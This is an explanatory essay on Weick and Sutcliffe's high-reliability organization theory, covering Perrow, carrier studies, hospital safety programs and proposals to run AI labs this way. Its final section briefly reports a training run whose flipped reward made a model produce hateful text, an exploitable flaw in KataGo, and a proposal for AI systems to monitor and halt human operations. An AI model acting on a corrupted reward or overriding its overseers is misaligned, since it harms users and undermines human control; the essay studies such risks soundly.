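# Weick and Sutcliffe's Managing the Unexpected and high-reliability organizations for AI labs

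## The studies behind the book and the dispute over whether accidents can be prevented

A high-reliability organization (HRO) runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. The usual examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power plants. *Managing the Unexpected* (first published 2001), by the organizational psychologist Karl Weick and the management scholar Kathleen Sutcliffe, is the best-known account of how such organizations work. Since 2018, some AI researchers have urged the companies that build powerful AI to follow the book.

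The research behind *Managing the Unexpected* began with carrier flight decks, an air traffic control center and an electric utility. Weick and Sutcliffe (2015) describe the problem common to all three as "a million accidents waiting to happen that didn't". This was puzzling because a prominent sociologist had just argued that accidents in such systems must happen sooner or later.

### Perrow and Three Mile Island

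The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 and set it out in full in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling, together produce accidents that no one can prevent. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) defines interactive complexity as the potential for parts to affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or cannot immediately understand. Tight coupling means that each part depends closely on many others, so a change in one quickly alters the rest. When complexity causes a surprise, tight coupling leaves operators no time to work out what it means. Perrow called the resulting accidents normal because they follow from the system's own structure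 and will happen in the long run, though not necessarily often.

Perrow's example throughout was Three Mile Island. In his account, *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), a relief valve stuck open and the reactor began to lose coolant. The control-room indicator showed only whether a signal to close had been sent to the valve, so the operators believed it was shut. Pressure then fell in the reactor core while it rose in the pressurizer, a connected vessel, and there was no direct measurement of the water level in the core. The operators feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can cause serious damage, so they throttled back the emergency pumps, depriving the core of cooling. They had little time to think because the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some other designs. So many alarms were sounding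 that the operators had to turn some off.

The same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had made the same choice. An engineer at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo asking the company to warn other plants, but the memo stalled there until after Three Mile Island. Perrow would not call this a failure of communication, because plants sent the regulator some 2,000 reports of significant events every year, and it became clear only afterwards which ones mattered. Some of the manufacturer's own experts had also shared the operators' fear about the pressurizer. The company eventually issued new instructions, but these proved dangerous at another plant a few months later and were replaced by something close to the old advice.

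Perrow therefore thought that the ordinary remedies could reduce accidents but never rule out this kind. Designers train operators for the failures they can foresee, usually one at a time, but failures can combine in nearly limitless ways. Each added safety device also makes the system more complex. In the 1984 book he added that complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and an organization cannot have both. He preferred to do without technologies whose worst accident would be catastrophic.

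### The Berkeley studies

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organizations that had many opportunities to fail in the way Perrow described but had not. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that the work began with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier USS *Carl Vinson*. People from the other two organizations in the study, the Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system and the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric, also attended. Roberts names the utility's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant as the third case, while the group's 1987 article names its management of the power grid. The researchers relied on intensive case studies because they found questionnaires and formal interviews of little value, since both require already knowing roughly what is going on.

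The aircraft carrier is the best-known case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, followed the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, under four captains in all, from training off California to the South China Sea. Flight operations worked even though the crew was young and largely inexperienced, almost all of it changed every forty months or so, and probably no single person in the Navy knew every task involved.

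Part of the explanation was redundancy. When an aircraft lands on a carrier, cables on the deck catch it and four machines below absorb the force. Separate teams in separate compartments set each machine by hand for the weight of the incoming plane. Too heavy a setting can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and too light a setting lets the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea. The crew repeat the settings aloud while as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening, and experienced listeners react at once to any departure from the routine. By its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, the *Enterprise* had needed about a million settings and had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Crews do not report errors that somebody corrects in time, so the records don't show how many errors they made. Veterans guessed that there had been six or seven serious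 ones across the whole fleet in twenty years.

Training was the second part. Because people were always leaving, everyone but the most junior was teaching one job while learning another, and Rochlin and colleagues describe the ship as "one gigantic school". They came to think the turnover helped, because a stable, well-practiced crew tends to stop paying attention. But when the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks to save money, the risks to people and equipment visibly rose.

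The finding about authority bears most directly on Perrow's argument. A carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but officers planned each day's flying by negotiating with one another, and the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck had a duty to halt flight operations on seeing danger, without asking anyone and without punishment for being wrong. Routine decisions followed rank, but in emergencies and at high tempo they moved to whoever knew most. If this is right, Perrow's dilemma about management is less serious than he thought, because one organization can switch between centralized and decentralized control within hours.

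### From structure to attention

Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined the Berkeley group. Perrow's 1981 article had already quoted his remark that people see what they believe as much as they believe what they see. Perrow used it to explain why operators cannot recognize a warning of something they have never imagined. Weick concluded, more hopefully, that if expectations govern what people notice, an organization can work on its expectations.

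Weick did so most fully in a 1999 paper with Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. *Organizing for High Reliability*, the Field Guide's digest of that paper, describes how it differed from earlier Berkeley work. The earlier work had catalogued the conditions found in reliable organizations, such as backups and flexible chains of command. The 1999 paper examined what people in them do from moment to moment to keep small errors from growing. Weick and his co-authors called this collective mindfulness, and the later books call it mindful organizing. They sorted these shared habits of attention and response into five processes, which became the five principles of the book. Four kept their names, and the fifth, "underspecification of structures", became "deference to expertise".

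The paper also contains the school's main answer to Perrow. He had treated complexity and coupling as properties of the technology that outweigh whatever people do. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld replied that neither property is fixed, because attentive people understand more of a complex system and can interrupt a tightly coupled one before trouble spreads.

Much then depends on whether there is anything to notice in time. Weick and Sutcliffe build their case on weak signals, early and ambiguous signs of trouble that are hard to detect but still easy to act on. Later the trouble becomes obvious but hard to fix. Their opening example in the 2015 edition is Washington Mutual, an American bank that collapsed in 2008. Five years before the collapse, its compliance staff sampled 270 loans from its subprime arm and found 40 percent of them unacceptable because of a critical error. That rate would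 have looked bad even without hindsight, though Perrow's objection about hindsight has some force here, since anyone who knows the ending can go back and find a sign. The bank had the result and kept expanding its risky lending. Carrying on despite a clear warning is a common way to fail, and mindful organizing might well prevent it. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, competent people looked at their instruments and could not tell what the readings meant.

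*Managing the Unexpected* presented these ideas to managers in general. The subtitle of the 2001 edition referred to "high performance in an age of complexity", and that of the 2007 edition to "resilient performance in an age of uncertainty". Weick and Sutcliffe later described both editions as discussing processes that other organizations could adopt. The 2015 edition, the last before Weick's death in May 2026, focuses more on foundations. It gives each principle a full chapter and says much more about how people talk to one another and make sense of events, partly because a wildland firefighter, David Allen, had pointed out that Weick and Sutcliffe presumed people in HROs were already communicating. It also covers fields further from dangerous technology, such as banking, museum curating and fingerprint identification, and its preface warns readers against treating the principles as a checklist.

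### Near misses with nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of the American nuclear arsenal. That history seemed likely to support the Berkeley side, because the military was disciplined, the stakes were enormous, and there had never been an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan found in formerly classified archives a long series of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. He gives two chapters to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and one, under the heading of redundancy, to the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, Greenland.

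The crash at Thule is the kind of case he was looking for, because a precaution against accidental war created a new way for one to start. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs and was circling the base as a backup to its early-warning radar. If the radar went silent, the crew could tell commanders whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it or a cable had failed. The plane caught fire and crashed a few miles from the radar. If one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost the radar and the bomber at the same time, which is what they expected to happen in a Soviet attack.

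*High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the field, quotes Sagan as denying that his opponents hold a "naive belief" in human rationality. He credited them with the more plausible view that a well-designed organization can make up for people's weaknesses. He still concluded that the near misses were evidence against this view, and that the United States had avoided disaster more through luck and individuals' good sense than through its safeguards. La Porte replied in 1994 with an article called "A Strawman Speaks Up", a title that suggests he felt Sagan had misrepresented him.

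Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that one can read the same near misses as proof of how lucky the country was or of how well defended the system is. The Thule accident supports both readings, because the conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but the design of the weapons prevented a nuclear explosion. To choose between the readings, one would have to know how many safeguards still stood between each incident and a catastrophe, which a list of close calls does not show.

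### Reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks both sides of the dispute have misunderstood what causes accidents. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a component meets its specification over time and under given conditions, whereas safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A system can be safe without being reliable, or reliable without being safe. For example, a chemical plant is reliable but unsafe if it makes its product on schedule while poisoning the people who live nearby.

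Leveson's best example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe. When it deployed its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers had expected. The programmers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines and the probe crashed. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, and duplicating any of them would not have helped, because the fault lay in how they interacted. Leveson and her colleagues criticize HRO researchers for assuming that no accident will happen if every person and part works reliably. They make the same criticism of Perrow, because he too defined accidents as failures.

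They also doubt that the Berkeley cases ever tested Perrow's theory. Air traffic control is safe, they argue, because its designers made it loosely coupled: they divided the sky into sectors, limited the handoffs between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller can correct a mistake. Carriers in peacetime can delay or divert their planes. The sailor's authority is only to stop flight operations, which is almost always safe. Stopping is less simple at a busy airport, where pilots have broken off a landing for good reason and come too close to another aircraft taking off on a crossing runway.

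This seems to me the most damaging of the objections, although Perrow cannot take much comfort from it.

 

Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow placed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the systems most prone to accidents, although both have good safety records, while he placed mining lower, although it has historically been very dangerous. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how complex and coupled an industry was from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. Leveson sees coupling as something engineers choose. Weick and his co-authors also deny that it is fixed, but they rely on the people running the system, rather than its designers, to loosen it.

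HRO researchers have a partial answer on safety and reliability. Roberts reproduces Rochlin's 1993 criteria, which treat safety and service as separate demands that an HRO must meet together and cannot easily trade against each other. Rochlin and colleagues found more tension between safety and efficiency on carriers than in anything else they studied, so Leveson's group understates the conflict when they say that safety was the main goal in peacetime. The *Enterprise*, one of the two ships studied, ran aground off San Diego after the Navy combined two exercises that were usually separate. Dulac and colleagues are mistaken to cite that grounding as a sign of what combat does to reliability, because it happened in training. The lander case is harder to answer. An engineer could have saved it by asking, long before launch, what the leg signals would do during descent. Mindful habits might prompt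 that question, but answering it takes engineering analysis.

### The selection problem

The Berkeley group picked organizations with good records and looked for what they had in common. Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, and Leveson and colleagues object that it cannot show the shared practices caused the good records. Accident-prone organizations may also have backups, constant training and flexible authority. Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still chooses its cases this way.

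She adds that the researchers also knew little about these organizations' pasts, so they could not easily tell a practice that served a purpose from one that had merely survived. She illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, about an American artillery crew on the eve of the Second World War. Whenever the gun fired, one man stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war recognized the pose from an old drill, in which that man held the horses.

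Weick and Sutcliffe concede part of this in the 2015 preface, where they report that newer analyses found all three original units to be "best of their class". They take this as a reason to study further why those units were best and to describe how others can improve. It is also a reason to compare one of these carriers with an ordinary one that has the same aircraft and manuals but a worse record, which the original studies did not do.

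## The five principles and what happened when hospitals adopted them

The five principles rest on the idea that trouble is easiest to remedy early, when its signals are still weak. Weick and Sutcliffe observe that most people respond weakly to weak signals and strongly to strong ones, so they make their main effort when it no longer achieves much. Weick and Sutcliffe want organizations to respond strongly while the signals are still weak.

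Weick and Sutcliffe's example in the 2007 edition is a controlled burn that a crew lit in May 2000 at Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico. It was meant to cover 300 acres and remove fuel that could feed a larger fire. A band of flame an inch wide crept across the line into fresh grass and kept flaring up after the crew thought they had put it out. At three in the morning the man in charge, who had only six people left to hold the fire, asked for twenty more. The dispatcher said the request would have to wait for a supervisor, who came in at seven. The new crew arrived at eleven, and the fire escaped at one in the afternoon. Two days later the wind drove it into Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The damage came to about $1 billion.

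According to Weick and Sutcliffe, three of the five principles help people anticipate trouble: preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations. The other two, commitment to resilience and deference to expertise, help people contain trouble they did not anticipate.

### What people do under each principle

Preoccupation with failure means treating any lapse as a possible symptom of something wrong with the whole system. People report their errors, study near misses and spell out in advance which mistakes they most want to avoid. This guards against complacency after a run of success. In *Sense and Reliability*, an interview with Coutu (2003), Weick described an engineer who admitted that he might have short-circuited a Redstone missile that went out of control in testing. The rocket designer Wernher von Braun sent him a bottle of champagne. The engineer turned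 out to be right, which saved an expensive redesign. Weick also noted that the principle is awkward to apply at nuclear plants, where staff have to stay preoccupied with complete failures they seldom see.

Reluctance to simplify guards against treating a new event as a familiar one. When workers at a nuclear plant have to shut down an air supply, they check the system itself for valves and pipes added since the blueprints were drawn. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of the 2001 edition, reports that staff at Diablo Canyon remind themselves that they have neither experienced nor deduced every way the plant could fail. At Bandelier, the man in charge had rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale that someone had posted online by mistake, and nobody at five federal agencies had noticed the error. On the correct scale, his ratings would have made it a burn of moderate to high complexity,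 and he was not qualified to lead a high-complexity one. Weick and Sutcliffe accept that every organization must simplify to get anything done. They advise doing it deliberately and slowly, but give no rule for how much is too much.

Sensitivity to operations means keeping an up-to-date picture of how people actually do the work, which may differ from the plan. This gives small errors less chance to accumulate unnoticed. Managers depend on frontline workers for this picture, so when someone keeps quiet out of fear, the whole organization knows less than it needs to. The principle also covers how people interpret near misses. Leveson's group observed that the close calls with nuclear weapons could show either good luck or good defenses. Weick and Sutcliffe tell managers to treat a near miss as a sign of danger, because people who count it as a success become more confident that nothing needs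 to change.

Commitment to resilience assumes that some errors will get through. People train widely, rehearse worst cases, and practice improvising, so that an error does not disable them. Resilience also takes spare capacity. The crew at Bandelier had been working for close to thirty hours by the time help reached them, when the normal limit was sixteen.

Deference to expertise means that decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, regardless of rank. Otherwise, mistakes at the top combine with mistakes lower down and become harder to untangle. The dispatcher who waited for a supervisor deferred to authority instead. Weick and Sutcliffe add that long experience doesn't guarantee expertise, and that people can defer too much. When Paul Gleason, a renowned firefighter, took over at Bandelier on the Friday morning, others may have stopped checking the fire themselves because they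 trusted him to catch anything important.

The 1999 paper called this principle "underspecification of structures", a description of the organization itself. The Field Guide explains that the formal hierarchy was loose enough for decisions to reach the people with the knowledge. The later name, which describes how people should behave, is easier to teach but leaves out the organization's structure. A company can therefore tell its managers to defer to experts without changing who has the power to approve anything.

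### Washington Mutual

Weick and Sutcliffe apply all five principles to Washington Mutual, and they treat the compliance staff's 2003 review of loans as an early sign of failure. An internal flyer had told staff that "a thin file is a good file", since less paperwork left more time for selling. One loan application included a picture of a mariachi singer said to earn a six-figure income, but the borrower was not the man in the picture and did not earn that income.

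The bank made a costly simplification when it treated subprime borrowers, who could not qualify for an ordinary mortgage, like everyone else. Kevin Jenne, a market research manager at the bank, filmed 80 hours of interviews with high-risk borrowers and repeatedly found that they did not understand their loans. The minimum monthly payment covered only part of the interest, the bank added the rest to the debt, and the payment could later jump from $800 to $3,000.

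Operations suffered because the bank bought other lenders faster than it merged their systems. Staff left mortgage payments unrecorded in boxes and charged penalties to customers who had paid on time. In March 2007 a federal examiner noted that the bank had just hired its ninth head of compliance since 2000.

In Weick and Sutcliffe's account of resilience, Washington Mutual had little reason to prepare for defaults because risky loans look profitable at first, when few borrowers have defaulted. The bank had set money aside for losses but used it up quickly once investors made it buy back bad loans. People in an HRO also know whether they are in normal, high-tempo or crisis mode. At Washington Mutual, lower-level employees were asking why the chief executive, Kerry Killinger, had not declared a crisis, while he wanted to buy another subprime lender.

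The bank's treatment of its risk officers is the clearest part of the case. In spring 2005 the chief risk officer, James Vanasek, warned the executive committee that the bank was thinking of taking on more risk at exactly the wrong time. The committee did nothing, and Vanasek resigned soon after. His successor, Ron Cathcart, told Killinger that a federal regulator was about to downgrade the bank. Killinger replied that he did not like to hear bad news and left before Cathcart could finish explaining that delivering it was his job. From late 2007 the bank kept Cathcart out of board meetings. By the end of that year, it had made 90 percent of its home equity loans without asking borrowers to prove their income.

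Weick and Sutcliffe expect readers to object that finding such mistakes afterwards is like shooting fish in a barrel. They answer that they are trying to create the barrel. Events come without labels as they happen, and people can use the five principles to decide where to look. This is a reasonable defense of the principles as a guide to attention, but it does not show that organizations that follow them have fewer disasters. A diagnosis made after a failure is weak evidence for that, because the principles are so broad that an analyst could find lapses in almost any failed company. A real test would include banks that had equally bad loan reviews and survived, as well as attentive banks that failed.

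The case also suggests that the bank lacked checks on its lending more than it lacked attention. Its compliance staff, its market researcher and two chief risk officers had all seen the trouble, but none of them had the power to stop the lending in a company whose managers told everyone that "we are all in sales".

### Audits and informed culture

The last three chapters of the 2007 edition deal with audits, culture and day-to-day management. The audits are questionnaires on which people rate how well statements describe their organization. The statements on failure, for example, cover whether managers actively look for bad news and whether people report significant mistakes that nobody else has noticed.

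Weick and Sutcliffe borrow their account of culture from the psychologist James Reason, who argued that a safe organization has an informed culture, in which the people in charge know what is going on. An informed culture has four parts. In a reporting culture, people tell others about their errors and near misses. In a just culture, they can do so without being punished for honest mistakes, though not for recklessness. A flexible culture lets control pass to the people with the relevant knowledge when events move fast, and a learning culture changes its practices in response to the reports. The parts depend on one another, because few people will report an error if they expect punishment, and people will soon stop reporting if nothing changes.

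*Developing organisational resilience* (Klockner, 2017) describes a model that Sutcliffe and the management scholar Timothy Vogus published in 2012. In this model, top administrators build the conditions for mindfulness into their strategy, front-line workers notice problems and respond to them, and middle managers carry information between the two groups.

Managers can use an audit to learn how staff see their unit, but it doesn't show whether units with high scores have fewer accidents. Researchers have mostly studied that question in hospitals, because hospitals have many similar units and count their errors.

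### The nursing survey

*The Safety Organizing Scale* (Vogus and Sutcliffe, 2007) turned the five principles into nine statements for nurses to rate. One statement is that nurses handing over to the next shift usually discuss what to look out for, and another is that they rapidly pool their expertise when a patient is in crisis. In 2003 and 2004, Vogus and Sutcliffe surveyed every registered nurse in 13 American Catholic hospitals in the same health system. About half replied, a total of 1,685 nurses in 125 units. The researchers counted the medication errors and patient falls that 94 of these units reported over the following six months.

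Units with higher scores reported fewer medication errors and falls, in a statistical model that controlled for the number of patients per nurse, the nurses' education and experience, the type of unit and other differences. The model predicts that a unit scoring one point higher than another would report about half as many medication errors and slightly more than half as many falls. A full point is probably a big gap, though, since only about a fifth of the variation in nurses' answers was between units.

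The study counted reported errors, and a unit can have few reports because its nurses keep quiet. The 1999 paper cited research by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors because their nurses were more open about them. In Vogus and Sutcliffe's own data, units whose nurses trusted their manager more also reported more medication errors, other things equal. But the study may understate how many fewer errors mindful units make. If those units report a larger share of their errors, as the theory predicts, then the difference in actual errors is larger than the difference in reports. Vogus and Sutcliffe also found that nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to the units with more reported errors and falls, which suggests that the reports reflected more than a willingness to report.

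I would worry more about cause and effect.

 

The study surveyed units about their existing habits, so it doesn't show what happens when a hospital adopts the principles. The model did not control for how many errors each unit had made before the survey, so staff in units with good records may simply have rated their own habits more highly. Something else, such as a capable head nurse, could also have produced both the habits and the record. The nine survey statements measured a single quality, so the results don't show which of the five principles matters, or whether a hospital needs all of them.

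### Hospital programs

Genesis Health System, based in Iowa, did adopt a patient safety program. Cropper, Harb and colleagues (2018), in *Implementation of a patient safety program at a tertiary health system*, describe its seven elements, which include short safety meetings, safety coaches and recognition for staff who made a "good catch". They report that serious safety events fell steadily over nine years. The hospitals now belong to the MercyOne network, whose *Awards, Honors and Accreditations* page lists zero serious safety events for fiscal 2017, 2019 and 2020.

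Sustaining an improvement for nine years is impressive, as is the figure of zero, but Cropper and colleagues infer that the program worked only from seeing events fall as its parts were introduced. They had no similar health system without such a program for comparison, so they can't separate its effect from everything else that changed in American hospitals over those nine years. Genesis's own safety officer, chief medical officer and risk specialists investigated the events, and four of the five authors worked at Genesis.

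*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) is the newest review of such programs. It is a scoping review, so it maps the research without grading its quality. A search for work published since 2016 returned 3,305 records, and eleven studies qualified. Morales and colleagues conclude that the principles improve patient safety, but their evidence on the most serious events is mixed.

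The best result comes from 32 children's hospitals that joined a shared program between 2012 and 2015. Serious safety events there fell by 32 percent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 days of patient care, and eight of nine common kinds of hospital-acquired harm became less frequent. This result compares the same hospitals before and after, so it has the same weakness as the Genesis report. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, later compared 25 children's hospitals from the same network with one another. Hospitals that scored higher on high-reliability practice overall did not have significantly less serious harm, though those that scored higher on safety culture, one component of the score, did. That finding is at most a hint, because the study tested several components on just 25 hospitals.

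Morales and colleagues also include a study that Vogus co-wrote and that covers the same number of nurses as the 2007 survey, 1,685. It almost certainly uses the same data, so its finding that certain management practices are associated with fewer errors and falls is not independent support.

The largest adopter is the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for American veterans. It began with a pilot at the Truman medical center in 2016. Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues (2022), in *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care*, found that staff there reported more low-harm events. They also found that, relative to the agency's other hospitals, deaths and complications improved but the rate of serious safety events did not change. Morales and colleagues report the serious-event result correctly in their results section, but in their discussion they count Truman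 among the places where serious events fell. With that corrected, the study of the children's hospital program is the only one of the four they compare on this point that found a fall.

In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework in a Large Integrated Health Care System*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) followed 139 of the agency's hospitals from 2019 to 2023. They compared the 18 hospitals that started using the framework first with the other 121, whereas the Truman study had compared a single hospital with the rest of the agency. The early group gained more on some measures of safety culture, including openness about errors, and reported more close calls. Events that harmed patients rose slightly in the early group and fell in the rest, perhaps because staff in the early group had become more willing to report them. The groups did not differ significantly in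 serious safety events, which are harder to overlook.

That result is weaker evidence against the principles than it appears. Morales and colleagues describe the 121 hospitals as not having adopted the program, but 54 of them started it in 2020 and the other 67 in 2021. For most of the study, early adopters were therefore being compared with slightly later ones, which would have made any benefit hard to see. Serious events are also rare, so random variation can hide even a real reduction.

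An earlier review, *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (Veazie, Peterson, Bourne and colleagues, 2020), done to prepare for the veterans' program, found that adoption was associated with better outcomes but rated the level of evidence as low. The reviewers called for control groups observed at the same time as the hospitals in the program. *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), a later review for the federal agency responsible for health care quality, found only two studies that met its criteria.

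The veterans' program now covers 170 medical centers, according to *Frontline Supervisor Perspectives on Enabling High Reliability and Fostering a Just Culture*. Because the program started in three waves, the agency could have created the missing control group at little extra cost by choosing at random which hospitals went first. The hospitals still waiting would have shown what happens without the program, at least for the first year or two.

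## Proposals to run AI labs as high-reliability organizations

Hospitals adopted the five principles to reduce errors they could already count, whereas advocates of high reliability in AI cite how little anyone understands the technology. Nuclear plants still have accidents even though their engineers work from settled theory and test components to extremes. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues point out in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that AI developers have no such theory and often cannot explain, even in hindsight, why a design works. Developers therefore cannot list in advance the ways a system might fail, so they need an organization that notices trouble early and keeps it from spreading.

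In one of their examples, OpenAI researchers were training a model to write helpful, uplifting text. During a code cleanup, they accidentally flipped the sign of the reward, the score that training is meant to increase. The model began producing hateful and sexually explicit text, and the run went on all night. The bug was tiny, and anyone reading the output would have seen that something was wrong.

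Other flaws stay hidden much longer. Computers seemed to have mastered the board game Go by 2016, but researchers later found a weakness in KataGo, a leading Go program, that let human amateurs beat it consistently. A developer also has little hope of recalling an AI system once outsiders have copied it. If this is right, a long run without accidents is a poor reason to relax, and preoccupation with failure suits AI even better than it suits hospitals.

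### Organizations that deploy AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, applied the theory to organizations that use AI. He argued that powerful technology magnifies human mistakes, so the people and the AI system together must form an HRO. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, the US Navy had already adopted HRO practices on its Aegis cruisers, which carry an autonomous defense system, after one of them shot down an Iranian airliner and killed everyone aboard.

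Dietterich discusses all five principles and gives the fifth its 1999 name, underspecification of structures. In his version, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Reports of anomalies go to the whole organization instead of up a fixed chain, in the hope that someone with the right knowledge will see them. The memo about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse might have got further under this rule, although it would have competed for attention with thousands of other reports.

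His most ambitious lesson is that engineers should build the principles into the AI system itself. The system should monitor its own behavior, the human team and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It should combine several different models, so that a mistake in one does less damage. People should be able to understand its structure and predict what it will do, and it should replan as events unfold instead of following a fixed policy. It should also recognize when a problem is beyond its expertise and pass it to the right human.

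Some engineers now apply the same idea to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) matches all five principles to features of a design that splits a task into steps, runs each step redundantly and takes the consensus answer. It counts the consensus as deference to expertise. But a majority can overrule the one participant that is right, which is nearly the opposite of what Weick and Sutcliffe meant.

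Dietterich's second lesson is that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. The South Wales police published results from 15 deployments of face recognition at public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so 91 percent of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich considers this typical, because police who don't want to miss anyone must set the system to flag weak matches. With about 180 alarms per event, officers could plausibly check each one by hand, look for patterns in the errors and keep the list of warrants accurate.

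An officer with a face-recognition body camera, facing someone believed to be armed, could not do any of this. The software might be equally accurate in both settings, but there is time to catch its mistakes only at the public event. Perrow would have called the body-camera case tightly coupled. Dietterich did not know what checks the South Wales police made, so his example shows only that a reliable procedure is possible at a public event.

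He also wants AI systems to monitor the humans for faults such as overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and to have the power to halt operations when they detect one. The lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's deck has a similar duty. But stopping flight operations is almost always safe, as Leveson's group observed, while stopping in the middle of surgery is not. The monitor would probably also have the same weakness as the face recognition system. If dangerous lapses are rare, most of its alarms will be false, and the staff will learn to ignore them.

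### Companies that develop AI

Andrew Critch and David Krueger drew on HRO research in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), citing La Porte, Rochlin and Roberts. They wanted principles for delegating work to AI systems, not for running a lab. One of their research directions, which comes close to sensitivity to operations, would arrange AI systems like the staff of a company, with AI "middle management" sending reports that humans can read. They noted that this could fail if a company in a hurry assigned too few people to read the reports, or if people who privately worried about a rare catastrophe felt too uncomfortable to mention it.

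Other researchers have written about the labs themselves. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) lists traits of HROs that in substance cover all five principles. Hendrycks and colleagues concentrate on preoccupation with failure and add that AI will require more than HRO practices. They strongly emphasize safety culture, in which everyone treats safety as a goal of the work rather than a constraint on it. They also want staff to keep a questioning attitude, constantly challenging current conditions to find errors, which is close to the principle of reluctance to simplify.

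Hendrycks and colleagues use the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that an organization can fail even without competitors. The space race had largely faded by then, yet NASA launched despite evidence of potentially fatal flaws. But they also describe a culture at NASA of keeping up the pace of launches, so the agency was under pressure even without the rivals that AI labs have.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan attributed the Challenger disaster to the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of departures from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, see the same conditions throughout the technology industry, including constant rush work and cultures of "no bad news". They recommend senior positions for safety staff, serious self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons" who doubt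 every claim that a system is safe. Citing Roberts, they describe HROs as places where everyone shares responsibility for safety and some people have the job of questioning safety claims. This description covers Weick and Sutcliffe's principle of preoccupation with failure and much of their principle of reluctance to simplify.

Kroll and colleagues are warier than Weick and Sutcliffe of relying on front-line staff. They follow Leveson in treating safety as a property of the whole system, and they object that many current methods pass responsibility for it to front-line developers or to customers. Weick and Sutcliffe's principle of deference to expertise could have the same effect in a company that makes junior staff responsible for noticing problems but gives them no power to fix them.

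The case for change is most pressing at a lab that plans to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, as OpenAI has proposed. Before every increase in capability, the lab's leaders must decide whether the next system is safe to run. Advocates of high reliability argue that the plan protects nobody unless the leaders can refuse to proceed for as long as necessary. Everyone with real influence has to be ready to stop, including the researchers who do the hardest technical work, because those researchers can take what they know to a less careful company.

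Stopping a project is difficult. The signs of danger may be subtle, and people easily overlook one that would make them abandon a major plan. A manager who halts a project has to find other work for the staff, who may otherwise fear for their jobs and press for a restart. Employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around the rules, especially if they have learned elsewhere that many safety rules are for show. People who have worked with dangerous viruses in biology labs describe similar habits, such as putting off a filter change when a protective suit signals that one is due.

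Advocates want reliability to rank among a lab's top three priorities and fear that many managers would put it around seventh. The number three comes from management experience, not from a study. Changing a culture takes constant attention, and whoever leads the effort needs the chief executive's clear backing. Skeptics reply that only the first priority counts, because anything below it gives way when the two conflict. A small group of leaders may be able to balance several aims, but they would still have to decide in advance which one yields when a safety concern threatens a launch date.

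Advocates also want labs to start adopting these practices well before their systems become dangerous. Genesis, whose record they cite, took most of a decade to reduce its serious safety events, and failures are far easier to see in a hospital than at an AI developer.

This argument depends less on the five principles than on the authority to stop work, which the Berkeley group found on flight decks and which Washington Mutual's risk officers lacked. Using that authority on a carrier delays some aircraft, but an AI lab would lose much more by pausing indefinitely, because its rivals would have time to overtake it.

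### Rules and outside checks

A company under that kind of pressure may not change on its own. Nuclear plants and air traffic control are extensively regulated, and it is hard to know how careful they would be without it. Several proposals would therefore have outsiders require or inspect the habits that HRO researchers describe.

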